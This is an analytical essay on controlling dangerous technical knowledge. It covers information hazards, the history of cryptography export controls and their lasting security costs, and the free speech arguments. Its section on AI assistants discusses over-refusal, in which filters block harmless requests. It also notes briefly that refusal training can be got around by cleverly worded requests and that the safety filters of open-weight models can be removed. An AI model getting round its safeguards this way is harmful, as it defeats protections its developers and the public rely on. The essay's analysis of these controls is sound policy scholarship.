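# Restricting dangerous technical knowledge: free speech, leaks, and AI assistants

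## What is controlled, and what would count as success

Information control is any rule or practice meant to keep technical knowledge from some or all people, by law, secrecy, licensing or refusal. Governments have tried to restrict knowledge of nuclear weapons, cryptography, drug making and homemade firearms. More recently, the companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude have made them refuse some questions about weapons, biology and computer security. Much of what governments tried to restrict has spread anyway, and some people conclude that such controls don't work. Some think the controls were wrong whether or not they worked, and others think an imperfect control can still prevent harm.

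American nuclear law is an extreme case. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, "restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, regardless of who produced the data or where. In *Loose Talk*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on American nuclear secrecy, Shapin (2021) explains that this made atomic knowledge "born secret". A physicist with no government job or access to government files could, in principle, create a secret by working something out independently. Passing such data on with intent to injure the United States could bring life imprisonment or death.

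### Hazards, facts and skills

The case for any such law starts from the claim that true information can do damage. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) introduced the terms usually used to discuss this claim. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He described many types. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without specifics. For example, once people knew that fission could drive a bomb, a well-prepared team could work out much of the rest. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that anyone may look up, because there are countless ways to do harm and pointing out the most potent ones shortens a malicious person's search.

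Calling something an information hazard doesn't establish that anyone should suppress it. Bostrom did not try to estimate how common these harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, and he thought that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. Suppression can also backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Most of the knowledge in dispute also has both lawful and harmful uses (it is "dual-use"), so restrictions meant to stop poisoners may also hinder toxicologists.

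How much people can learn from a document depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Explicit knowledge can be written down and copied. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from an expert, and documents convey it poorly. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes two sociologists of science who base the distinction on whether knowledge can travel by "impersonal means" such as papers and computer files. A baker, for example, can write down the weights of flour and water, the oven temperature and the baking time, but most people learn how well-kneaded dough feels through failed attempts or by working beside someone who knows.

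Secrecy rules act mainly on explicit knowledge, so they matter most for technologies that consist almost entirely of it. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021) for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Wellerstein gave the extreme example of a computer virus, whose written code is already the finished technology. With most technologies, a reader still has to turn the text into practice. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, judged that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the work. These are forms of friction, meaning the added time, cost, skill or risk that an obstacle creates for someone who can still succeed. Such friction can lessen over time. Dennis's example is PCR, the standard method of copying DNA, which in its early years worked in a laboratory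 only if a technician there had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine that any laboratory can buy.

### Where a control can act

A control can act at five points between an idea and a harm.

1. Discovery. Researchers or their funders leave some work undone, or set limits on it, as biologists did for their own gene-splicing experiments at the Asilomar conference in 1975.
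2. Publication. An author, a journal or a government holds a finding back. Scientists and officials fought over this from 2011, when experiments on H5N1 bird flu raised the question of what the journals should print.
3. Distribution or export. Some people already have the knowledge, and a rule governs who else may get it. Tony Benn, then Britain's technology minister, complained to his diary in 1968 that his country could pass none of its nuclear technology to anybody without American permission.
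4. Access to materials and equipment. A supplier or a customs officer stops the chemical, the metal or the machine.
5. Use. The law punishes the act, or a company cuts off a customer who attempts it.

Only controls on discovery, publication and distribution restrict knowledge as such. One policy often does several of these things at once, which makes the difference easy to miss. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites both Asilomar and the H5N1 dispute as precedents for restricting the spread of research, though Asilomar was at least as much about which experiments to run and how. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) describe a similar sequence, the Misuse Chain, in which someone acquires the means, misuses them, causes harm, and faces a response. They note that much of the export control connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention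 targets dangerous chemicals and their precursors rather than information about how toxic they are or how to make them. They expect that restricting access to research insights will usually be a blunt measure, though sometimes a warranted one.

American officials argued over this choice after the Second World War. Some wanted to control the world's uranium and thorium ore and let the physics become general knowledge, but in 1946 Congress chose to guard the knowledge. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) shows the same preference for physical controls. It lists limits on releasing "exceptionally dangerous procedural information" as one safeguard among many, alongside screening by the firms that sell materials and synthesise DNA, human sign-off on high-risk experiments, and incident reporting.

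Learning from history requires keeping the five points separate. If a weapon stayed rare because one ingredient was hard to buy, its rarity doesn't show that keeping the design secret worked. Export controls may still have done some good even where a weapon spread despite a secret design.

### Three standards of success

People who argue about whether a control "worked" often have different tests in mind. Three are worth separating, and each can have a name.

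Containment means the knowledge never reaches the people the control was supposed to keep it from. It fails with a single leak, which here means any spread of controlled knowledge by disclosure, theft, copying or independent discovery. Few controls meet this standard for long. Shapin writes that stores of secrets have historically "leaked like sieves". He retells the story of a senator who argued for tighter secrecy on live television in November 1949 and blurted out that American scientists were working on a bomb a thousand times more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima.

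Delay means that the knowledge spreads later than it otherwise would have. When D'Agostino asked whether American nuclear secrecy had failed, Wellerstein said the most charitable argument for it is that secrecy may not stop other countries from getting the bomb, but may "slow things down" and leave more time for diplomacy. Wellerstein didn't find the argument crazy, but said evidence for it is hard to find. Bostrom describes a military version, in which the leading country expects all its discoveries to leak eventually and relies on staying a few steps ahead.

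Reduced use means that fewer people act on the knowledge, whether or not it is public. This standard matters because of attention hazards. If drawing attention to a published fact can raise the risk, then leaving the fact obscure or making it tedious to find can lower that risk.

A control can fail to contain information and still reduce its use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government bans a manual, and within a week anyone who looks hard can find a copy on a foreign website. Without the ban, a thousand people would have read it, most of them out of curiosity, and ten would have tried what it describes. With the ban, three hundred find it and five try. The ban has failed to contain the manual and has barely delayed access, but it has halved the number of attempts. Attempts fell proportionally less than readership because the people who persist tend to be the ones who most want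 to act. A *Spycatcher* effect would reverse this result, producing more readers and more attempts than if the government had kept quiet. And if the five who gave up chose another method, the harm may not have fallen at all.

Containment, delay and reduced use are progressively easier standards to meet, but harder to check. One copy in the wrong hands shows that containment has failed. To measure delay, a historian has to estimate when the knowledge would have spread without the control. To measure reduced use, someone has to count the people who would have used the knowledge but didn't because of the control. A defender of friction can therefore always say that things would have been worse without it, so the claim needs better evidence than that.

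None of these standards accounts for a control's downsides. Anderljung and Hazell describe a Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Restrictions can also do harm collectively that is hard to see in any one of them. Wellerstein finds it very hard to argue that releasing any one small technical fact would improve democracy, but he thinks the accumulation of so many secrets has silenced discussion of nuclear policy, even where plenty of information is public.

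### How an AI assistant withholds an answer

An AI assistant is built on a large language model, which first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. At that stage, it has no particular tendency to refuse anything. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) points out that a model given the title of a weapons manual will probably continue the manual, and may do so accurately if the facts were in its training text.

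A developer can start by leaving dangerous facts out of a model's training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends doing this selectively for sensitive data, such as restricted pathogen sequences, but concludes that such filtering is insufficient by itself because further training can partly restore the missing abilities.

The developer can also train the model to refuse. In the common method Millière describes, human raters compare several answers to the same risky request, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developer then adjusts the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly. An assistant trained this way will decline to explain how to make a bomb. But it may still retain what it learned earlier, and Millière thinks the training instils only shallow habits, which a cleverly worded request can get around.

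A filter is separate from the model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) describes it as a second layer, run by the provider, that screens questions and answers before or after the model runs. A filter doesn't have to lead to a refusal. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a less capable model answered questions on some topics in its place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and acknowledges that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. The filters on the later Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and high-risk security work, such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They do so about 55% less often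 than Fable 5.1's filters did in early testing.

The last method is graded access, which gives vetted users answers or models that the general public can't have. The big companies now practise it openly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and computer security, while organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. OpenAI announced a pilot for security work in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service, on the ground that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes finer controls. Experts would split a topic such as handling a dangerous pathogen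 into pieces of knowledge, judge how often each piece serves harmless and harmful ends, and control each one accordingly.

Refusals, filters and vetting all control distribution, since the knowledge exists and the developer decides who gets it and in what form. Filters and vetting also depend on the developer keeping the model on computers it controls. Users can often remove such measures from an open-weight model, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Anderljung and Hazell mention that users of early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its safety filter with trivial effort.

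These methods therefore start at a disadvantage if the standard is containment, and at least one developer has a more modest aim. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states the objective as making it "difficult or unappealing" to access a model's dangerous capabilities, which is close to the standard of reduced use.

### The three positions

The first position is that controls don't work, because the knowledge gets out and people who mean harm find it, while the burden stays on everyone else. The free speech position is that people should be able to teach and learn true facts, including dangerous ones, and in the United States its defenders can cite the First Amendment. Defenders of controls answer that friction, meaning extra time, money, skill or risk, will stop or slow some people even after a leak.

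People often hold the leak and free speech positions together. In *Silenced by Design*, an essay prompted by Microsoft's Copilot declining to summarise published material on the war in Gaza, El Touny (2026) treats AI refusals as a form of censorship and also calls censorship futile. These are separate charges, and neither supports the other. Wellerstein doubts that nuclear secrecy has provided much security and has called it at best "security theatre", but Shapin reports that Wellerstein doesn't oppose state secrets as such. People can also defend free speech without thinking controls are futile. Bostrom suggests that perhaps the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free speech is that norms of truth-telling are fragile, and that convenient exceptions would wear them down. Someone who holds that view could accept that banning the manual would halve the number of attempts,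 and still say that the government has no right to ban it.

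## The position that controls leak, and its strongest case, cryptography

The leak position makes a factual claim about how knowledge spreads, so history can count for or against it. It has five premises.

1. Copying knowledge costs almost nothing.
2. If one person can discover something, other people can and will.
3. One leak is enough, because nobody can call the copies back.
4. Suppressing a piece of knowledge tells people that it's worth having.
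5. Law-abiding people obey the control and bear its cost, while people who mean harm get the knowledge anyway.

If all five are true, a control protects almost nobody, and most of the people who pay for it were never dangerous.

The cypherpunks, a group of programmers, mathematicians and hackers who began meeting in the early 1990s, thought they could settle the dispute over controls on cryptography by writing encryption software and giving it away. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, Hughes (1993) told anyone who disapproved that "software can't be destroyed" and that nobody can shut down a widely dispersed system. He added that laws against cryptography reach only as far as a nation's border.

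Civil liberties groups emphasized the burden more. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign complained in *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) that export controls were still the "most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption. The burden fell directly on open-source programmers, who let anyone read and reuse their code. Criminals could simply download cryptographic software, but Hecker (2000), in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*, advised Americans who wanted to distribute it to consult a lawyer first.

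Officials have long known that trying to suppress a secret can draw attention to it. In the early years of the US Atomic Energy Commission, physicists outside the government began to publish books and articles about the bomb. Shapin explains that censoring these works would have confirmed that they contained real secrets, so the commission's standard reply became "no comment". The Justice Department accepted that risk in 1979, when it sued to stop a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

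### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Simple mathematics underlies the premise that one leak is enough. Suppose that *n* people hold a secret and each has a probability *q* of leaking it in a given year. The probability that one holder doesn't leak it that year is 1 − *q*. If the holders act independently, the probability that nobody leaks it is (1 − *q*)^*n* over one year and (1 − *q*)^(*nt*) over *t* years.

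Take *q* as 1%, which would mean rather trustworthy people.

| People who know | Chance the secret lasts ten years | Time until a leak is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 69 years |
| 10 | 37% | 7 years |
| 100 | 0.004% | 8 months |

Only the product of *n* and *t* matters, so a hundred people keeping a secret for one year run the same risk as ten people keeping it for ten. For a hundred people to have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for ten years, better vetting would have to cut the yearly risk of a leak from each person from one in a hundred to about one in 9,500.

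The model assumes that the holders are independent and identical, but one stolen file can expose what all of them know. It also assumes that each holder knows everything, though an organisation can divide a secret so that no single person can give it all away. And it leaves out discovery by outsiders. If people elsewhere have a 10% chance each year of working the secret out for themselves, it has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years, even if no holder ever talks.

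More important for this argument, the model covers only the time up to the first leak. It treats telling one foreign agent the same as posting on the internet, and it has no term for whether anybody then reads the material, understands it or acts on it. So although the formula is a strong argument against containment, it is a weak one against delay or reduced use. In fact, it predicts a delay. The middle row of the table gives seven years, which is a long time in some fields and might satisfy an official who wanted secrecy only for that long.

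### Public-key cryptography, discovered twice

The discovery of public-key cryptography shows how much the outsiders matter. Until then, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages, so armed forces had to distribute and guard enormous quantities of keys. In the 1960s James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that this was unavoidable.

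Ellis changed his mind after reading a wartime report from the Bell Telephone company. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that the report's unknown author proposed protecting a phone call by having the listener add noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears only noise, but the listener knows what noise he added and can subtract it. The two callers need no shared secret because the recipient helps disguise the message.

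Ellis asked himself in bed one night whether ordinary encryption could do the same, and within minutes he proved that it could in theory. His proof used three enormous public look-up tables. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender, who uses it with the second table to scramble the message. The recipient then unscrambles the message using the third table and the secret number. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper who has all three and sees everything the two people send each other still can't read the message.

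He described this in a secret report in January 1970 but did not know how to make it practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in November 1973, using the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Malcolm Williamson then devised a method for two strangers to agree on a secret number while an eavesdropper listens.

A toy version of Williamson's method takes only school arithmetic. Two people agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17. The first secretly chooses 6, raises 3 to the power 6, divides by 17 and sends the remainder, which is 15. The second secretly chooses 7, does the same and sends 11. The first then raises 11 to the power 6, the second raises 15 to the power 7, and each divides by 17. Both get a remainder of 8, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11 can find the secret powers by trial and error because the numbers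 are so small. If 17 is replaced with a suitable prime about 600 digits long, no existing computer is known to be able to find them.

Outside GCHQ, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University suggested the general idea in a paper of June 1976. That November they published the method for agreeing on a number in *New Directions in Cryptography*. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the system now called RSA, which Ellis considered essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ did not officially disclose its own work until 1997, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

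The academics worked out GCHQ's ideas without a leak, so the loyalty of its staff couldn't keep them secret. Ellis's idea was public within about six years of his report, and Cocks's method within three and a half years of its invention. Hellman and his student Ralph Merkle also published another scheme that, according to Ellis, GCHQ hadn't anticipated, though it later turned out to be weak.

GCHQ's silence presumably delayed public knowledge of the idea by those six years, but it's hard to say whether the delay was worth anything. Hannigan (2016), in *Front doors and strong locks*, a speech he gave as director of GCHQ, said that the high cost of computer processing had held back early development and that the internet later made the technique essential. In the early 1970s, GCHQ may have been keeping secret a technique that hardly anyone could yet have used.

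### The NSA and the academics

*New Directions in Cryptography* delighted other academics and alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) quotes in Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency "regarded the [Diffie-Hellman] technique as classified" but accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material.

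In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published Hellman's papers, to warn that its authors might be breaking arms export law. Reporters at *Science* discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Inman could point to a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

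Hellman and two of his students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present their work at Cornell University that October. Stanford's lawyer thought this was legal, but warned Hellman that if a court disagreed, the university couldn't go to jail for him. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, so they stood on the stage while Hellman gave their papers. Nothing happened to any of them. By then it was too late to stop the ideas. *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and RSA's inventors received 7,000 requests for the technical report.

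The government had more legal power over inventions, because the Patent Office could order an applicant to keep quiet. In April 1978 it did this to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he explained its principles to anyone outside the federal government. The same month it silenced Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle, who had invented the Phasorphone, a voice scrambler for CB radio. Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that nobody told them who had ordered this or why.

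Some of the NSA's own experts thought the Phasorphone order was pointless. According to the agency's history, excerpted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021), Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought so many similar systems were already public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman decided to "err on the side of national security" and asked for the order anyway. The inventors protested, newspapers reported the dispute, and the government withdrew both orders before the end of 1978. This fits the premise about advertising, since few people would otherwise have heard of a scrambler for CB radio.

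Inman then sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history called his bill "dead on arrival", since both Congress and the Carter administration wanted less Pentagon control over commerce. Hellman doubted that such a law could have worked anyway, because researchers who couldn't publish a paper would "give 100 talks" before submitting it.

In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, along with the NSA's general counsel, to find a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed that researchers voluntarily send the NSA their cryptography papers when they submitted them to a journal. Davida was the only member to object, partly because he thought a voluntary system might become compulsory.

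By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under this system. It thought two had implications for national security, and Wallerstein reports that everyone was satisfied with the outcome in both cases. The system ran for about a decade before it "fell apart", as Inman recalled, because cryptography had acquired so many uses. It is hard to call the system either a success or a failure, because what the NSA feared most was a "blockbuster" paper, and the blockbusters had appeared before the reviews began.

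The agency had more success influencing research funding and technical standards. It reviewed grant applications to the National Science Foundation, but it approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, because his proposal was worded so generally that the reviewers missed what the NSA's history calls "the threat". It also pressed IBM to shorten the key in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that banks and businesses came to use widely. IBM's design had a 64-bit key, the NSA wanted 48 bits, and they settled on 56. Removing one bit halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made the cipher 256 times easier to break by trying every key.

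The NSA's influence over standards, which Corrigan-Gibbs judges "particularly effective", affected which ciphers people used. Anyone could read about stronger ciphers, but companies hesitated to build products around them because a non-standard cipher is harder to deploy and sell.

### PGP, Clipper and the length of keys

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email and files, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had broken US export law. In January 1996 prosecutors closed the case without charging him.

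U.S. export rules covered software but not printed books, so in 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version and rebuilt the program from them. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein and the law professor Peter Junger challenged the rules in court as restrictions on speech. In *RIP George Davida, veteran of the original crypto wars*, Patti (2026), who had published cryptographic software in those years, credits Davida with protecting research, Hellman with protecting discussion, and Zimmermann with protecting distribution.

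In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced an alternative to PGP, a "voluntary program" built around the Clipper chip (quoted in ACM, 1994). The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen in. Few people wanted such a telephone, and the plan faded within a few years.

Export limits were the main control that remained. An American company could sell strong encryption at home, but until 1996 the State Department treated products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, as the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In late 1996 the Commerce Department took over most of the licensing. It let companies export 56-bit products, which have about 65,000 times as many possible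 keys, if they submitted a plan for products with "key recovery", a way for the authorities to get the key.

Meanwhile, other countries were making their own encryption products. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. Britain made the most, followed by Germany. Estonia and Iceland were among the newcomers. Hoffman and colleagues considered the foreign products comparable in quality, on average, to American ones.

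People who argue that controls leak often cite this count, and fairly, since a buyer anywhere could get encryption without breaking American law. But Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, partly funded it. The count also doesn't show how many people used the products. Hoffman and colleagues confirmed only 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, as using ciphers they classed as strong. Many of the others still used DES, the cipher whose key the NSA had helped to shorten more than twenty years earlier.

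In January 2000 the government largely relaxed its controls on encryption exports. Under the new system, described in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials would review a product once before its sale abroad, and companies would report exports afterwards. The government would still vet sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

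### A cost that outlasted the controls

The export limits kept doing damage after the government relaxed them. In the 1990s, engineers designed the system that encrypts traffic between web browsers and websites, first called SSL and then TLS. To comply with the export rules, they included deliberately weak "export-grade" modes with 512-bit keys. (Public-key methods need much longer keys than ciphers like DES, and 512 bits is short for one.) After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many website operators left them on so that very old software could still connect.

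In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker positioned between a browser and a website force the connection down to the export-grade mode. The attacker could then break the weak key for around $100 of computing, according to Threatpost. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, found the flaw while testing how TLS software handles the many modes it must support. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 26.3% of all servers offering encrypted web pages were vulnerable, including 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust and 9.6% of those at the million most popular web addresses. A week after the announcement, the US Senate's website still accepted the weak keys.

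A second flaw, Logjam, followed in May. It affected Diffie and Hellman's key-agreement method, used in the toy example with 3 and 17. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, report that 8.4% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Of the vulnerable servers, 82% used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculations for that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. The vulnerability was more common among mail servers than websites. In one scan for Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), 14.8% of the servers that handled encrypted mail delivery were vulnerable.

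Some of these servers were used in elections. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) reports that an online voting system used an outside server vulnerable to Logjam during an Australian state election. One of the researchers belonged to the team that had found the flaw, but couldn't mention it in public during the election because browser makers were still fixing it. *Security Survey and Analysis of Vote-by-Mail Systems* (2020) found that the voter registration sites of Florida and Pennsylvania were still vulnerable. Between those two papers, a related attack called DROWN exposed 25% of popular sites, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*.

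These percentages measure exposure, and nobody seems to know how many people actually had their traffic read. The export rules weren't the only cause, since FREAK also needed bugs in the browsers and Logjam needed a mistake in the design of TLS. But neither attack would have been possible in that form without weak modes that existed only because of the rules. Adrian and colleagues think the designers of the rules intended that only the NSA could break the short keys. After two decades of faster computers and better algorithms, a team of academics could break them.

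This is the best evidence for the premise that the law-abiding bear the burden of controls, but it comes from one kind of control. The government had allowed companies to export a weakened product, and the weakness spread into everyone's software, including that of Americans the rules were never meant to affect. A secrecy order on a patent or a journal's decision to withhold a paper has drawbacks too, but it doesn't leave millions of servers vulnerable to attack.

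### What the controls slowed anyway

Hughes wrote that cryptography would spread "ineluctably" over the whole globe. Six years later, the Global Internet Liberty Campaign called export controls the most powerful obstacle to its spread. Both could be right only if knowledge of cryptography and its use spread at very different speeds.

Export controls seem to have kept strong encryption out of ordinary software even though the method was public. By 1977 anyone could send MIT a stamped envelope and get a description of RSA, yet in the mid-1990s a German bank still couldn't get strong encryption in a browser from Netscape or Microsoft. Hoffman and colleagues reprint a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that supplied it instead. Brokat grew from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years and took half the European market for internet banking. Critics of the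 controls used this example to show how much business American firms were losing. It also shows that the controls made encryption harder to get, because the banks needed a specialist supplier for something that could have come free with the browser. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA in 1996 likewise concluded that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of ordinary software.

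Inman's recollections are consistent with this. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the academics' ideas caught on much more slowly than he had feared, that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had projected, and that the harm to national security was smaller as a result. The NSA could still do much of its eavesdropping even though it no longer controlled the knowledge.

Some of this delay would have happened without the controls, and nobody has separated that part from the part the controls caused. Inman's own explanation was that "there was no demand" outside governments. Hellman added that people who do use good encryption often make mistakes that let an intelligence agency in. The National Research Council's *Policy Options for the Future* (1996) observed that new products take time to work their way into existing systems, and that abolishing export controls wouldn't by itself win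 American encryption a market abroad.

A defender of the leak position can reasonably reply that the controls hindered the wrong people. A foreign army or a careful drug trafficker could buy one of Hoffman's 167 strong products or download PGP, while someone checking a bank balance used whatever encryption came with the browser. This argument is better than the claim that controls do nothing, and the record supports much of it. But it leaves out that the NSA also wanted to read the traffic of foreign officials and companies who weren't especially careful, and weak defaults probably helped with that. Judged by the three standards, the controls had failed at containment by 1977, but they still caused some delay and some reduction in use until about 2000.

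### Whether encryption is a fair model for weapons

Encryption mostly protects people. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* lists uses such as guarding trade secrets from spies, private records from snoops and military secrets from foreign governments. When such a technology spreads, many people become safer, so the public may benefit when a control fails. Inman later came to a similar view. Asked whether he would make the same decisions again, he said he would have been more interested in how quickly strong encryption could protect private companies as well as the government, and he cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet.

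Encryption does help some people do harm. Hannigan complained that terrorists and child abusers used it to hide, though he opposed banning or weakening it. Even Hellman, in a 1977 memo to Stanford's lawyer, granted that tight control of cryptography had been enormously useful to the Allies in the Second World War. But he argued that computers had since changed the balance by giving businesses and private citizens something to protect. Far fewer people would have a lawful use for a new method of spreading a disease, although vaccine researchers might want to know about it. Even if a control on it only delayed a few people for a few years, that could matter far more than the same delay in reading somebody's mail.

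The premises also fit encryption unusually well. A copy of PGP is ready to use, like the computer virus in Wellerstein's example, so the premise about copying covers nearly all the work of acquiring it. The premise covers much less of the work of acquiring most weapons.

In 1982 Wallerstein warned against assuming that voluntary review would suit other sciences, because cryptography was unusually easy to supervise. A few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, published fewer than a hundred papers a year, and the agency with the strongest interest in those papers had the expertise to judge them. If control of publication couldn't last under those conditions, it should have less chance in biology or chemistry, where no single agency could read everything. But the review system ended when businesses everywhere began to need encryption, and most weapons have no such commercial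 demand.

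## The position that teaching dangerous facts is protected speech

Defenders of the free speech position hold that the state may not ban technical instruction to the public even if a ban would prevent some crimes. Evidence that controls work would therefore refute the leak position but not this one. Similarly, someone can oppose warrantless home searches while accepting that they would catch more burglars.

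This position is about what governments may do, because the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts only the state. A publisher who turns down a book on explosives doesn't violate anyone's First Amendment rights.

### Why protect instructions that help criminals?

The American law professor Eugene Volokh named the problem in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He defines such speech as any communication that, intentionally or not, provides information that makes it easier or safer for some listeners to commit a crime or cause certain other harms, or to get away with it. The definition covers bomb manuals, but also a thriller with a realistic poisoning, a news report that names a witness, and a driver flashing his headlights to warn others of a speed trap.

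Volokh groups these cases because a rule that judges write for the worst of them may also apply to the rest. If publishers lost protection whenever they knew that some readers would commit crimes, academic papers on software flaws could lose it too. So could the lists of boycott-breakers that civil rights activists in Mississippi handed out, which the Supreme Court protected in 1982 even though some boycott-breakers had been violently attacked.

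Most crime-facilitating speech also has lawful uses. Books on explosives teach chemistry students and help engineers build roads, and detectives need to know how poisoners work. Advice on taking an illegal drug more safely may save a life, although it also helps someone break the law. An author who publishes to everybody cannot separate the readers with lawful purposes from those with criminal ones.

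Public debate often depends on technical details too. Some people argue that gun control or the war on cannabis is futile because anyone can easily make a gun or grow cannabis at home, and voters can't judge that argument without some details. Publishing details can also shame a company into acting. When people publicised how easily a thief could open Kryptonite bicycle locks, the manufacturer first replied that the locks were still a "deterrent to theft". It later offered free replacements and expected to send out more than 100,000.

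Volokh also argues that if hundreds of experts are free to publish the flaws in a security system and none of them has found a serious one, the public has some reason to trust it. That reason disappears if the law forbids them to publish, because their silence is then no evidence that the system is safe.

Another reason is distrust of the officials who would decide which facts are too dangerous. An agency with poor security has a motive to classify descriptions of its failings. Officials also make honest mistakes. The NSA's reviewers approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA, but the agency silenced the inventors of a scrambler for CB radio. Outsiders can't easily check such decisions, because the evidence that a fact is dangerous usually includes the fact itself. Volokh says that restrictions would require more "unchallenged trust of the government" than free speech law normally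 allows, even for the gravest weapons.

Finally, listeners have an interest in hearing what speakers want to tell them, and they don't have to explain their curiosity to anyone. Volokh mentions an American magazine about wooden boats that had more than 100,000 subscribers, although industry experts guessed there were fewer than 10,000 such boats, not counting canoes and other small craft. Most of the readers presumably liked to imagine owning one. He thinks many people read books about picking locks or killing people for similar reasons.

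The argument from listeners has a gap, however. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon defended free speech on the ground that people should be able to hear reasons for acting and judge those reasons for themselves. As Volokh points out, Scanlon limited this theory to speech that offers reasons, which excludes speech that gives people "the means to do what they wanted to do anyway". Respect for listeners' judgement therefore protects a revolutionary's speech more directly than a bomb manual. A defence of the manual has to rely more on its lawful uses, its value to public debate and distrust of officials. The strength of the first two arguments varies widely from one fact to another. They are strong for a flaw in a bicycle lock and much weaker for the exact steps of making a nerve agent.

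### Incitement and instruction

American judges usually apply a rule from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) to speech that encourages crime. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating crime after he told a rally filmed for television that there might have to be some "revengeance" against the government. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action.

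Imminence matters because it determines whether other people have time to answer the speaker. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote in 1927 that if there is time to expose a bad argument through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". An angry crowd outside a jail may act before anybody can answer the speaker, while someone reading a pamphlet at home has time to hear the other side.

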